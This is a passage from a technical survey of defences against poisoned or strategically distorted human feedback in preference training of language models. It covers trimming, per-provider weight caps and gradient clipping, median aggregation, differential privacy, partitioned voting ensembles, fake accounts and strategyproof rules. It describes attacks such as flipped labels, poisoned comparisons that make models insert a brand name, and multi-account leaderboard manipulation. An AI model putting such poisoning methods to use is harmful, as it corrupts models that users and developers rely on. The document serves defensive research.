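Yang and colleagues present the 30% attack as a severe stress test, not as an estimate of what happens in practice. They repeated the targeted attack with smaller budgets on 6,000 comparisons from each of three datasets. The table gives the results for Stanford Human Preferences. The divergence here covers only the two answers in each held-out comparison, so these figures can't be compared with the earlier ones.

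| Corrupted share | DPO | DPO with penalty | Trim-K | Trim-K with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.015 | 0.030 | 0.018 | 0.030 |
| 10% | 0.035 | 0.034 | 0.042 | 0.034 |
| 20% | 0.076 | 0.040 | 0.087 | 0.038 |
| 30% | 0.110 | 0.043 | 0.126 | 0.039 |

When 5% of the labels were flipped, the penalty did more harm than the attack, doubling the divergence. On HH-RLHF, it raised the divergence from 0.015 to 0.039 at 5% and from 0.034 to 0.048 at 10%. The penalty reduced the damage on all three datasets only when at least 20% of the labels were flipped. Even then, nearly all of the benefit came from the penalty rather than from trimming. The smallest attacks were also the least successful. Flipping 5% of the labels closed only about a third of the gap to the target gradient.

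A developer has to choose K without knowing how many labels are false. The guarantee no longer holds if K is too small, and training loses honest data needlessly if K is too large. In the larger experiment, with clean data and K set to 48,000, the divergence was 0.018 for Trim-K and 0.007 for Soft-Trim-K.

Yang and colleagues also fixed the true corrupted share at 20% and varied the assumed share from 0% to 32%. On Stanford Human Preferences, raising the assumed share increased divergence from 0.074 to 0.089 for plain Trim-K but reduced it from 0.039 to 0.036 for Trim-K with the penalty. They then selected the best K for each method by comparing its models with a cleanly trained one on held-out data. For plain Trim-K, the best K was zero in eight of nine runs. Developers could not select K this way in practice, because it requires a cleanly trained model, which they would use instead.

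The results were similar for the small neural network used earlier to measure how impacts change during training. With 30% of the labels flipped, the divergence was 0.213 for DPO, 0.141 with the penalty, 0.297 with trimming and 0.115 with both the penalty and trimming. Recalculating the impacts every 500 steps reduced the divergence with both to 0.106. The guarantee does not cover this network because the network is not log-linear.

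None of these tests involved fine-tuning a language model, where the ranking could behave quite differently. Long answers can have much larger gradients in a language model, so Trim-K might delete many of the comparisons that include them, regardless of how dangerous those comparisons are.

### When the attacker can rewrite whole records

Trim-K assumes that the attacker only flips labels. An earlier theoretical paper, *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024), assumes a stronger attacker, who inspects the data and then changes anything he likes in a share ε of the records, including the features of the answers. Yang and colleagues list this paper among work on random noise, but its assumption plainly covers deliberate attacks. Its method trains a reward model and then a policy, so it does not contradict Yang and colleagues'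 claim to have the first version of DPO designed for such attacks.

The method is based on trimmed maximum likelihood. After filtering out comparisons with suspicious features, the developer fits a reward model, keeps the share 1 − ε of comparisons with the highest probability under the model, refits it to those, and repeats until the fit stops improving. Trim-K deletes data before training and without using the labels, while this procedure deletes the comparisons whose labels fit worst. If most labels on some question are false, it can therefore discard the honest ones, just as a redescending loss can.

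Mandal and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the data cover every direction in feature space well enough. The policy's shortfall from the best possible one then grows almost in proportion to the corrupted share, ε, when ε is small. Under weaker assumptions about coverage, the limit on the shortfall grows with the square root of ε or even its fourth root, so halving the limit requires cutting ε to a quarter or a sixteenth. In those cases, the method also considers all the reward models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one, and chooses a policy that performs well even under the least favourable of them.

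The assumption about coverage is demanding. When feature vectors have a length of at most 1, the strongest result requires a coverage constant ξ of at least 5ε, where ε is the fraction of corrupt records and ξ is the smallest average squared feature difference in any direction. The average squared length of a feature difference is then at most 4, and this total is divided among all the directions. With 384 features, as in Yang and colleagues' experiment, ξ cannot exceed 4/384, or about 0.01. The theorem could therefore apply only if less than about 0.2% of the records were corrupt, whereas that experiment corrupted 30%. Mandal and colleagues report only preliminary simulations in a grid world and leave tests on language models to future work.

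Developers who keep collecting comparisons during training can also use a defence from Yang, Lyu and colleagues' *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF*. The paper studies an attacker who intercepts the answers to a learner's questions, passes on honest answers about the behaviour he wants and makes everything else look worthless. The defence raises the learner's reward estimates by an amount that depends on the attacker's budget, meaning how many answers he can change, so the learner keeps trying options that he may have marked down. The paper proves that this defence withstands any attacker within that budget. As with Trim-K, the developer has to know the budget. The defence also requires new comparisons, which a developer with a fixed dataset cannot collect.

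## Limiting the influence of each person

Trimming and robust losses are applied to each comparison separately, so a person can evade them by submitting many comparisons that each look acceptable. Hilel and colleagues describe a common assumption that feedback from many users dilutes any one user's bad input. Dilution works only if people contribute similar amounts of feedback, and the standard loss does not ensure this.

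It is therefore often better to limit the influence of each provider than that of each comparison. A saboteur's comparisons all serve the same aim, and a limit on his total influence holds however many he submits. The standard loss ignores who provided each comparison. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the usual preference model assumes all annotators share the same preferences, although they differ in expertise, attention and values.

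### Capping how much each provider counts

Suppose 100 providers supply 10,000 comparisons of the same two answers, A and B. One provider supplies 5,000 and always picks B, while the other 99 supply about 50 each and pick A 90% of the time. At the start of training, every comparison contributes a gradient of the same size, so the heavy contributor accounts for half of the total gradient magnitude. Only 45% of the labels favour A, so DPO trains the model to prefer B.

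A cap limits the total weight of each provider's comparisons. With a cap of 100 comparisons, the developer weights each of the heavy contributor's comparisons by 0.02, and his share of the total weight falls to 100/5,100, or just under 2%. The model then learns a share of 88% for A. The developer could instead divide the weight of each comparison by the number its provider supplied. Each of the 100 providers then has 1% of the total weight, and the model learns a share of 89%.

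Both methods require almost no computation, even for the largest models, but they waste data. If the heavy contributor was honest, the cap leaves the 10,000 comparisons about as informative as 5,200. Equal weights also let someone who made one hasty comparison count as much as someone who made 50 careful ones.

A cap on each provider's share of the whole dataset does not limit their share of the data on a single topic. If four people supply all the comparisons on a rare question, each has a quarter of the influence on it. *Robust Sparse Voting* (2022) proposes a stricter condition for voting systems, under which removing any one voter changes each score by at most a fixed amount L. F malicious voters can then move a score by at most F·L, even if they are the majority. The condition limits honest voters just as much. If L is 0.01 and only four honest people vote, they can move the score by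 at most 0.04 from its value with no votes.

### Clipping each provider's gradient

Providers with equal weight can still have very unequal gradients. In the example, once the model gives A a 90% chance, the pushes within each honest provider's data cancel out. The heavy contributor's average push is still 0.9, because the model disagrees with all of his labels. To limit it, the developer computes the average gradient g of each provider's comparisons and shrinks it if it is longer than a chosen length C:

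g · min(1, C/‖g‖)

At any given step, replacing everything that one of n providers submitted now changes the average gradient by at most 2C/n. This holds even if the provider wrote answers with very large gradients. A bound on the gradient weight alone does not prevent such gradients. When β and the length of the feature difference are both 1 and C is 0.1, the model in the example learns a share of 89.9%. The heavy contributor lowers the share by 0.1 percentage points, compared with 0.9 under equal weights alone.

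Clipping limits a provider's influence at each step, so a provider whose feedback always favors the same change still moves the model until other people's feedback counteracts it. If nobody else addresses a question, clipping mostly slows the change that provider wants.

Clipping is also difficult with a large model, because it requires separate gradients and ordinary training only adds them up across a batch. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2021) reports that clipping individual examples adds significant computation and memory use in most implementations, and *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* (2021) introduces "ghost clipping" to save memory. A developer can clip by provider by processing one person's comparisons at a time and adding each clipped gradient to a running total, which saves memory but takes longer. *Mind the Privacy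 Unit!* (2024) evaluates a version that samples a fixed number of gradients from each user, which also limits how much a prolific user contributes.

### Replacing the average

Clipping still averages the providers' gradients. In distributed learning, many machines compute gradients and send them to a server. Researchers in that field have developed alternatives to averaging for when some machines are "Byzantine", meaning they may send anything.

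The trimmed mean takes each parameter separately, drops a set number of the highest and lowest values and averages the rest. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter. If fewer than half of the providers are malicious, the median for each parameter stays within the range of the honest values, and the trimmed mean does too if it drops at least as many values from each end as there are malicious providers. The geometric median treats each gradient as a single point and finds the g that minimises

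Σ ‖g − gᵢ‖

where gᵢ is the gradient of provider i. Each provider pulls on g with the same force at any distance, as in the ordinary median of the five reported times, so a minority cannot drag it arbitrarily far.

These rules can give quite different results. If three providers have the gradients (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), the coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), because two of the three values for every parameter are zero. The geometric median is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), the same as the average. Providers who write about different subjects may have gradients like these, and a coordinate-wise median could then discard nearly all of their feedback.

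Disagreement between honest people causes a similar problem. The table shows the share that the model learns for A in the running example and in a variant where 89 of the honest providers always choose A and the other 10 always choose B. The honest share is 90% in both cases. The equal weights row and all rows below it count each provider once.

| Rule | Each honest provider picks A 90% of the time | 89 always pick A, 10 always pick B |
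|---|---|---|
| No limit | 45% | 45% |
| Cap of 100 comparisons | 88% | 88% |
| Equal weights | 89% | 89% |
| Clipping at C = 0.1 | 90% | 99% |
| Trimmed mean, 5 dropped at each end | 90% | 93% |
| Median | 90% | tends to 100% |

In the variant, the stronger rules remove the ten dissenters along with the heavy contributor, because all eleven push in the same direction. The plain cap and equal weights come closest to the honest share here, although the plain cap protects least in the first case. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) warn in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* that treating a provider as an outlier can amount to rejecting a minority's viewpoint. They also note that the geometric median still leaves providers a slight incentive to exaggerate.

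Memory is the main obstacle to taking the median of a language model's gradients. A gradient for 7 billion parameters takes 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so 100 of them take 1.4 terabytes, and a median cannot be computed from a running total. Developers can avoid most of this memory use by training only a small set of added weights, as in low-rank adaptation (LoRA). They can also fit a separate reward model to each provider's comparisons and take the median of the models' parameters, aggregating only once. But each provider must then supply enough data to fit a model.

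Little work from 2025 and 2026 applies such rules to the feedback used to train language models. *Adaptive and Robust Cost-Aware Proof of Quality for Decentralized LLM Inference Networks* (2026) applies robust aggregation to a related problem, combining scores from evaluators of a model's outputs, some of whom may be malicious. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026), which studies messages between cooperating models, cautions that later attacks have bypassed some robust rules and that an honest participant can look like an outlier because it had information the others lacked.

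### From bad gradients to bad data

People who provide feedback submit comparisons, and the developer computes the gradients from them. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that protection against arbitrary gradients is still justified in some settings.

In their framework, each provider n has a personal model θₙ, and all providers share a common model ρ. Training minimises

Σ Lₙ(θₙ, Dₙ) + Σ R(ρ, θₙ)

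where Lₙ is the loss on provider n's data Dₙ, and R penalises the distance between a personal model and the common one. If R is λ times the squared distance, the common model is the average of the personal models. If R is λ times the plain distance, it is their geometric median, and no provider can pull on it with a force greater than λ.

The theorem assumes that the losses are convex, that the learning rate is constant, and that any provider who supplies enough honest data gets a personal model as close as they like to their own preferences, whatever the others submit. Suppose an attacker who can send any permitted gradients can steer the common model to some target with gradients that converge. Then, for any desired precision, some dataset brings the common model that close to the same target. The reverse also holds.

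To construct the dataset, the attacker finds a personal model whose pull on the common model matches the limit of his gradients. He then labels many examples exactly as that personal model would. By the assumption about honest data, training on these examples recovers that model, which pulls the common model to where the gradient attack would have taken it. The equivalence concerns where training ends up, so the dataset need not reproduce the gradient at every step.

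Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression satisfy the assumption about honest data if the examples cover every direction. A reward model with fixed features is a logistic regression on feature differences, so the theorem covers a personalised version of it. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, one attacker faced ten honest users with 6,000 images each. With the squared penalty, 2,000 fabricated images made the common model read every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on. Many of these images had pixel values outside the normal range, and an attack that kept to normal values needed far more images. With the plain-distance penalty, even an attacker who could send gradients directly failed.

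One machine that holds everybody's data can minimise the same loss, so the result also applies to central training, and collecting comparisons instead of gradients does not by itself make a developer safer. However, the attacker may need a very large dataset, and the theorem does not bound its size. The construction also assumes that a provider can be sure of getting the personal model he wants, which would no longer hold if each provider's total weight were capped. Ordinary reward models have no personal component, but for a single convex model trained on pooled data, Farhadkhani and colleagues cite separate work from 2021 that achieves arbitrary manipulation by adding enough data.

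The proof does not extend automatically to deep networks, because their losses are not convex and no single list of parameters represents a provider's preferences. Swapping two neurons, together with their connections, changes the parameters but not what the network computes. The theory essentially covers training a last layer on top of a frozen network, and Farhadkhani and colleagues report a successful attack on an image classifier in this setting. To carry out their attack on a language model, an attacker would need to write answers whose internal features match chosen values, which a provider who only labels answers cannot do.

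### Privacy as a limit on influence

Differential privacy was designed to stop a trained model from revealing whose data it learned from, but it also limits what any one person can do to the model. At the level of users, it requires that for any two datasets D and D′ that differ only in one person's contribution, and any set of possible trained models,

P(a model in the set, training on D) ≤ e^B · P(a model in the set, training on D′) + δ

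B is the privacy budget, which papers usually write as ε, and δ is a very small number. Suppose the set consists of all models with some harmful behaviour. If training on honest data has a 0.1% chance of producing such a model, one dishonest provider can raise that chance to at most about 2% when B is 3. When B is 8, e^B is nearly 3,000, so the inequality allows any probability up to 1. The budget also adds up across people who collude. When B is 3, two of them can raise the chance to at most about 40%, and the inequality sets no limit for three.

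*Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Zhang, Lei and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to aggregating language-model feedback by provider. At each training step, its method draws a batch of users and averages the gradient over each user's comparisons. It discards a user's gradient if fewer than half of the batch's gradients are close to it, and always keeps it if at least two thirds are. It then averages the remaining gradients and adds random noise. The privacy guarantee covers only the labels, because the method treats prompts and answers as public.

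Before removing outliers, the method checks that the average user has at least four fifths of the batch close by, and it stops training if the check fails. Ignoring the noise in the check, a tight cluster of about 11% of users far from the rest would be enough to make the check fail. A small minority could therefore block training, whether its members are coordinating or sincerely have unusual tastes.

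The simplest way to get privacy is to flip labels at random, but this works poorly when each person supplies many labels. With 50 comparisons per user and a B of 8, the developer would have to flip 46% of them. Zhang and colleagues trained models on Reddit summaries from 1,800 users with 50 comparisons each, then used GPT-4 to compare the results with a model that had no preference training. With Gemma-2-2B, their method produced a useful model at a B of 8, winning 63% of the time, but that budget offers almost no formal protection against a malicious provider. At the stricter B of 3, it won only 39% of the time, which is worse than no preference training. Removing outliers may well give more protection in practice than the budget implies, but the experiments measured quality and noise and did not test resistance to poisoning.

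Model size may also matter. *Differentially Private Fine-tuning of Language Models* states that the noise grows with the square root of the number of parameters. However, *Large Language Models Can Be Strong Differentially Private Learners* found that larger models gave better results and that the dimension of the updates did not explain performance.

### Separate models that vote

All of these methods still train one model on everybody's feedback. The alternative is to divide the data into separate groups, train a model on each and let the models vote. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, introduced this defence for image classifiers. A corrupted record can affect only the model trained on its group, and even in the worst case that model can only move its vote from the winner to the runner-up. The result therefore stands against k corrupted records if

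votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up ≥ 2k + 1

A result of 15 votes to 5 is safe against 4 corrupted records. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the result for at least half of their test images against more than 500 inserted images on a dataset of handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a harder dataset of photographs.

*Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes assigning records to groups with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns each record into a group number. If the developer applies the hash to the account name instead, all of a provider's comparisons land in one group, and k is the number of providers. The heavy contributor in the running example would control one vote in 20, however much he wrote, but the other 19 models would have only about 250 comparisons each to learn from.

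Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, applied the method to language models, though their guarantees hold for a given number of corrupted comparisons, not a given number of corrupt providers. They split HH-RLHF into 20 groups, trained a model on each with DPO, and had the models vote on every token of an answer. With one corrupted comparison, they could guarantee that the first token would stay the same for 86% to 95% of prompts, depending on the model. With nine, this fell to between 10% and 46%, and the guaranteed opening averaged less than one token. A vote with a run-off between the leading tokens raised the first-token figure for nine comparisons to between 42% and 62%.

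Their method did much better against an actual attack. Ghitu and Wicker poisoned 10% of the comparisons using Fu and colleagues' attack, which inserts a name. On OLMo-1B, the attack's success rate for "Tesla" fell from 48.9% with a single model to 5.7% with the vote, and the rate with the vote was no higher for any other combination of model and name. At this level of poisoning every group contains false comparisons, so the guarantee does not apply. Voting probably helped because it suppresses anything that each model does less than half the time. Each model also trained on only a twentieth of the data, which may have weakened the attack by itself. The test does not separate the two effects. If the poison had made most of the models mention Tesla reliably, the vote would have preserved the behaviour.

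Every group's model must also run for each answer. In a further test, on supervised training for choosing software tools, Ghitu and Wicker used 500 groups, and running the models one after another on a single processor raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds. Running them in parallel removes the delay but requires far more hardware. The guarantees are also pessimistic, because they assume that one bad record can change a model's vote to anything. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) uses the internal details of the voting networks to calculate the worst case for false labels.

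### When one person has many accounts

Each of these guarantees applies to accounts rather than people. If the heavy contributor faces a cap of 100 comparisons per account, he can regain half of the total weight by opening 50 accounts and submitting 100 comparisons from each. Under equal weights he would need 99 accounts, but he could submit a single comparison from each, which is much less labelling. Facebook removed some 6 billion fake accounts in 2019 alone, according to *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022).

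The most detailed analysis of the costs concerns public leaderboards, where users vote on which of two anonymous models gave the better answer. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) gives the cost of an attack with N actions as

⌈N/m⌉ × price per account + N × price per action + cost of identifying the models

where m is the number of actions that the site allows per account and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. Without any defences, one account is enough and the total is about $440, nearly all of it for identifying the anonymous models. Someone who rates the answers of a single known product does not have that expense.

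Requiring a login tied to a phone number or an established social media profile raises the price per account, and honest people usually have a number or profile already. Losing anonymity may also change how people behave. Rate limits reduce m. The paper suggests basing them on ordinary users' behaviour, for example the median, although this would also restrict the more active half of honest users. CAPTCHAs raise the price of each action, but attackers can pay services to solve them.

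A site can also look for unusual voting patterns. In the paper's simulations, a statistical test caught attackers who voted at random on the models they had no interest in, but missed those who followed the public ranking. Publishing a slightly altered ranking exposed these attackers too, but it also misinformed everyone else. Votes can be harmful even on pairs that do not include the model they are meant to help. In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) raised models by two or three places by adding strategic votes equal to less than 2% of the total, some of them on such pairs.

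None of these checks stops an attacker who pays real people to vote, as the 2025 paper acknowledges. Hiring annotators under their own names makes duplicate accounts much harder to create, but it does not show that the annotators are sincere. Test questions with known answers catch careless workers, but a saboteur who lies only about medicines will pass a test on anything else. *Crowd-PrefRL* (2024), which deals with reinforcement learning outside language models, compares users with one another, estimating each user's accuracy relative to either the majority or a cluster of like-minded users. Using clusters is fairer to honest minorities, but fifty fake accounts that agree with one another could also look like a cluster.

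Developers also need to know which account each comparison came from. El-Mhamdi and colleagues describe being able to trace data to its source as a critical security condition. A company that collects its own feedback can record the account, but one that downloads a public dataset without account identifiers cannot cap, clip or group by provider.

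## Removing the reward for exaggerated feedback

Capping each person's influence does not stop people from using that influence dishonestly. Suppose three people report how detailed they want a model's answers to be, as a number. Their honest reports are 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9, and the developer uses the mean, 0.5. If the third person reports 2.1 instead, the mean rises to 0.9, which is exactly what he wants. The other two have the same incentive to report lower numbers than they really want.

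The median is 0.4 in both cases. The third person could only change it by reporting less than 0.4, which would move it further from what he wants. The median is therefore strategyproof, meaning that no provider gains by misreporting, whatever the others report. According to *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions* (Chen, Podimata and colleagues, 2018), Hervé Moulin proved that every strategyproof rule that chooses a single number and treats people alike takes the median of their reports and some numbers fixed in advance.

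### Exaggerating with binary labels

A provider who only picks the better of two answers has no score to inflate, which removes some of the opportunity to exaggerate. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) proves that ordinary training on pooled comparisons is strategyproof if honest providers always mark the answer they prefer, each provider's share of the labels on each question is fixed, and people use the model on the same mix of questions. The proof also assumes fixed features and a model that samples its answers with the probabilities it has learned. Each label then shifts those probabilities a little towards the marked answer, so a false label only hurts the person who gives it.

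Exaggeration becomes possible again when these conditions fail. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an honest provider with a reward gap of 0.5 in favour of A picks A only 62% of the time. If he always picks A instead, each label correctly shows which answer he prefers, but together the labels imply a much stronger preference than he has. Suppose nine other providers have the same gap in favour of B and label honestly, and all ten label the pair equally often. By always picking A, he raises its share of the labels from 40% to 44%.

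He can also rate more often, or rate only the prompts where he disagrees with others. The choice of comparisons can determine which answer the reward model ranks first. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a population in which majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It shows that a reward model trained on only the first two comparisons ranks A first, though most people prefer C to A.

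Outright lies can help annotators get their preferred answer chosen when the developer wants the single best answer. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) explain in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* that a standard reward model with a penalty on large rewards ranks answers by their average win rate against all the others. This resembles the Borda count, a voting rule that can give annotators a reason to misreport (*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, 2026). Suppose three of five annotators rank the answers A, B, C, and the other two rank them B, A, C. If everyone compares every pair once, A wins 8 comparisons and B wins 7. If the two annotators who prefer B falsely mark C as better than A, A's total falls to 6 and B comes first.

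### What one strategic provider can gain

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study developers who estimate each provider's preferences separately and then choose the policy (a rule for choosing answers) with the highest average reward. Each of k providers has a list of weights θ on known features, and an answer's reward to a provider is the weighted sum of its features. The developer gives each provider n fixed comparisons to label, so providers cannot choose prompts or rate more often. A strategic provider labels as if he had different weights.

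The paper's simplest example has two answers, each scored on two features. Answer a scores ½ on both, while b scores ¾ on the first and 0 on the second. Provider 1 cares only about the first feature, with weights (1, 0), and provider 2 only about the second, with weights (0, 1). If both are honest, the total reward is 1 for a and 0.75 for b, so the developer chooses a and provider 1 gets 0.5. If provider 1 instead pretends to dislike the second feature, labelling as if his weights were (1, −1), the apparent totals become 0.5 for a and 0.75 for b. The developer then chooses b, which gives provider 1 a reward of 0.75 and provider 2 nothing. The same kind of lie also works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method that maximises the reward of the worst-off provider.

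A single provider can do far more damage than this. For example, ten honest providers might each care about accuracy with a weight of 0.1, while an eleventh wants something that neither of the two answers has much of. The first answer is accurate, and the second has no accuracy, a trace of what he wants and a great deal of a feature nobody cares about. He claims to care about that feature with a weight of 1, the largest allowed, and narrowly outweighs the other ten combined. He gains only the trace of what he wants, while total welfare falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

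This is a worst case, because it requires honest preferences so weak that one extreme report can match all of them combined. Rescaling every provider's weights to the same length would stop this version of the attack, but it would also erase real differences in how much people care.

### The price of a strategyproof rule

Kleine Buening and colleagues then prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method can achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare. Their proof treats choosing an answer as an election and applies the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem and its extension to rules that use chance. According to that extension, every strategyproof voting rule is a random mixture of rules that let one fixed voter decide and rules that choose only between two fixed outcomes.

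Suppose 100 providers each have a different favourite answer, which they value at 1, and all share the same second choice, which they value at 0.99. They value every other answer at almost nothing. The shared second choice would give a total value of 99, but a rule that lets one provider decide would pick that provider's favourite, for a total of about 1. A rule that can only choose between two fixed answers does no better if there are enough possible answers, because most pairs leave out the shared one.

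The limit of 1/k cannot be lowered in general, because letting a randomly chosen provider decide achieves at least that much on average when no rewards are negative. A guarantee of 1/k is still poor for a developer with thousands of providers, though most groups agree more than the one that produces this limit.

Making linear regression strategyproof can similarly increase error. In the usual version of the problem, each person reports one number, the developer fits a formula to all the reports, and each person wants the formula's prediction for him to be close to his true number. Chen and colleagues show that minimising the sum of absolute errors is strategyproof even against groups who coordinate their lies. This remains true if the developer gives people different fixed weights or adds a convex penalty. However, they prove that any strategyproof method can have at least twice the squared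 error of ordinary least squares.

*Tight Efficiency Guarantees for Strategyproof Linear Regression* (Huang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exact worst-case factor is d + 1 for a formula with d parameters. Choosing at random among strategyproof rules does not improve it. If lying only has to be unprofitable on average, and people care about the absolute size of their errors, the factor stays below 2. Whether strategyproofness is practical for a developer therefore depends partly on what people care about and on whether the guarantee must hold in every case or only on average.

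### A median of reward models

Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem to avoid the 1/k limit. Their method, the Pessimistic Median of MLEs, uses maximum likelihood estimation (MLE) to fit a separate set of reward weights to each provider's labels, and draws a region of plausible values around each set. For every combination of plausible values, it takes the median weight across providers for each feature. It chooses the policy with the highest worst-case reward across these medians. This pessimism keeps the method from relying on answers that look good only because there is little data about them.

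The crucial assumption is that the developer can adjust every feature independently. The average feature values that policies can reach must form a box, so that any achievable value of one feature can be combined with any achievable values of the others. When the weights are known exactly, the best policy maximizes each feature with a positive median weight and minimizes each feature with a negative one. The method is then a majority vote on each feature, and a provider can change the result only by voting against their own preference.

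Features of real answers are rarely so independent, since a thorough answer is usually a long one. The two answers in the earlier example do not form a box, because more of the first feature means less of the second. Suppose three providers have weights (1, 0.4), (0.7, 0.3) and (0.5, 1). The medians are 0.7 and 0.4, so answer a totals 0.55 and b totals 0.525. The first provider prefers b. If he reports a weight of 0 for the second feature, its median falls to 0.3, the total for a drops to 0.5, and b wins. So when the answers do not form a box, a provider can gain by lying even if the median is used.

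Even with the box, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because the developer has to estimate the weights from noisy labels. A provider who slightly likes detail may, by chance, appear to dislike it. Labelling as if he cared more makes this less likely, so some exaggeration can still pay. With probability at least 1 − δ, his gain is at most a constant times

κ · √((d + log(k/δ)) / n)

where d is the number of features and κ is large if his comparisons reveal little about some behaviour the model could adopt. Halving this limit takes four times as many comparisons from each provider.

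Kleine Buening and colleagues also argue that the policy approaches the best average welfare as the number of providers and the data from each grow. The second of two terms in their error bound is proportional to k/√n, where k is the number of providers and n is the number of comparisons from each. If k doubles, n must quadruple to keep that term the same.

The first term is more doubtful. Its proof relies on the median of the providers' weights approaching their mean as more providers join, which is true of symmetric distributions but not of skewed ones. If 90% of providers have a weight of −0.1 on some feature and 10% have a weight of 2, the mean is 0.11, but the median stays at −0.1 however many providers join. The method would then minimise the feature, even though more of it would raise average welfare.

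### The geometric median

The geometric median does not depend on the choice of features in the same way. Everyone pulls on it equally hard at any distance, so claiming a more distant preference in the same direction gains nothing. A person can still gain by misreporting his direction. *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with three people, one of whom wants something very far away. Three equal pulls balance only when they are a third of a turn apart, so one of the other two can move the result towards his target by changing the direction of his pull. If he reports honestly, the result ends up about 1.15 times as far from his target as it does when he misreports.

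They prove that no fixed limit on this ratio holds in every case. The gain is largest when the others disagree mainly along one line, such as a polarised political question. The geometric median moves easily along that line, and a strategic person does best by reporting a view closer to the line than his real one. If everyone does this, reports become more polarised than people's actual views, which increases the incentive to misreport again. Farhadkhani and colleagues' later work on personal models described the incentive to exaggerate as slight, which is true only when opinions vary about equally in every direction.

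For a large group whose reports come independently from a smooth distribution, El-Mhamdi and colleagues do find a limit. Let Λ be the ratio between the greatest and least curvature of the average distance around the geometric median. The honest result is then at most about 1 + α times as far from a person's target as the result of his best lie, where α depends on the curvature and satisfies

(1 + Λ)/(2√Λ) − 1 ≤ α ≤ Λ − 1

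When Λ is 1, α is zero and no one gains by lying, but α is at least 0.25 when Λ is 4 and at least 4.05 when Λ is 100. A developer could weaken people's pulls along the polarised directions, which in principle restores strategyproofness for a large group. El-Mhamdi and colleagues leave open whether the right correction always exists and how to compute it.

The coordinate-wise median gives people less incentive to exaggerate. It is strategyproof for individuals who want the result to be close to their own point, meaning that none of them can gain by misreporting it alone, though coordinated groups can still manipulate the result. Both rules limit sabotage by a minority, even where they leave some reward for exaggeration.

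### Whether robust losses remove the incentive

The three reports from the start of this section show how a robust loss affects incentives. The table gives the estimate for different values reported by the third person, who wants 0.9.

| Rule | Reports 0.9 | Reports 1.5 | Reports 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| Huber, c = 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Tukey, c = 2 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
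| Median | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Huber's loss has bounded influence, so exaggeration can raise the estimate from 0.50 to at most 0.60, a smaller gain than with the mean. If c were 0.3, the honest report would already have the maximum influence. The estimate would be 0.45, and reporting a larger number would not change it.

Tukey's redescending loss ignores the report of 3, which leaves the third person worse off than if he had been honest. But a report of 1.5 gains him as much as it does under Huber's loss, so his best strategy is to tell a plausible lie. Tukey's loss also creates an incentive to understate, since someone who really wants 3 would get 0.30 by saying so and 0.60 by claiming to want 1.5.

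Losses for comparisons behave similarly. Under DPO, a false label still pushes the model in the direction the provider wants. Dr. DPO discounts implausible labels, so a provider who contradicts an overwhelming consensus loses most of their influence, but one who answers every close comparison the same way keeps it.

Strategyproofness can depend on small details of the loss. Absolute loss weights errors above and below the prediction equally. Chen and colleagues give an example of a regression with several features in which weighting these errors 0.4 to 0.6 instead lets someone benefit from lying. The same change doesn't create an incentive to lie when the model estimates a single number.

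### Scoring and paying providers

A developer can also make exaggeration costly later. In *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024), providers repeatedly report the probability that people will prefer one answer to another. The developer averages the reports with a weight w for each provider, trains the model and learns from its customers which answer they actually preferred. It then updates each weight:

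new w = w · (1 − α × average squared error)

where α here is a step size. Squared error makes honesty the best way to keep one's weight. If a provider believes the probability is 70%, reporting 0.7 gives an expected squared error of 0.21, while reporting 1 gives 0.30. With five providers and 100 rounds, Hao and Duan's formula sets α to about 0.12, and a provider who always exaggerates in this way ends up with about a third of the weight he would have kept by being honest. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (2017) had already shown that this works for squared error but not for absolute error. In this example, reporting 0.7 has an expected absolute error of 0.42, and reporting 1 has only 0.30.

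Hao and Duan prove that the total error exceeds that of the best single provider by an amount that grows only with the square root of the number of rounds, so the average excess per round shrinks to zero. The excess per round does not shrink to zero with a plain average or a median. They also find that the median encourages lying, which seems to contradict the earlier results, but providers in their game have a different goal. Each wants the rule to select his own report, so everyone tries to guess where the median will be.

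The scheme's main weakness is its assumption that providers care about weight for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that people care about what the model ends up doing. Someone with a single cause might report honestly for months and then use the weight he has built up to influence one question, and in the last round he has no future weight to protect. The scheme also needs a later observation that settles who was right. Customers can provide one for a summary, but on a question of taste, a provider with unusual preferences would look inaccurate. Hao and Duan's simulations generated both the providers' preferences and the correct answers at random, so they did not test how people respond.

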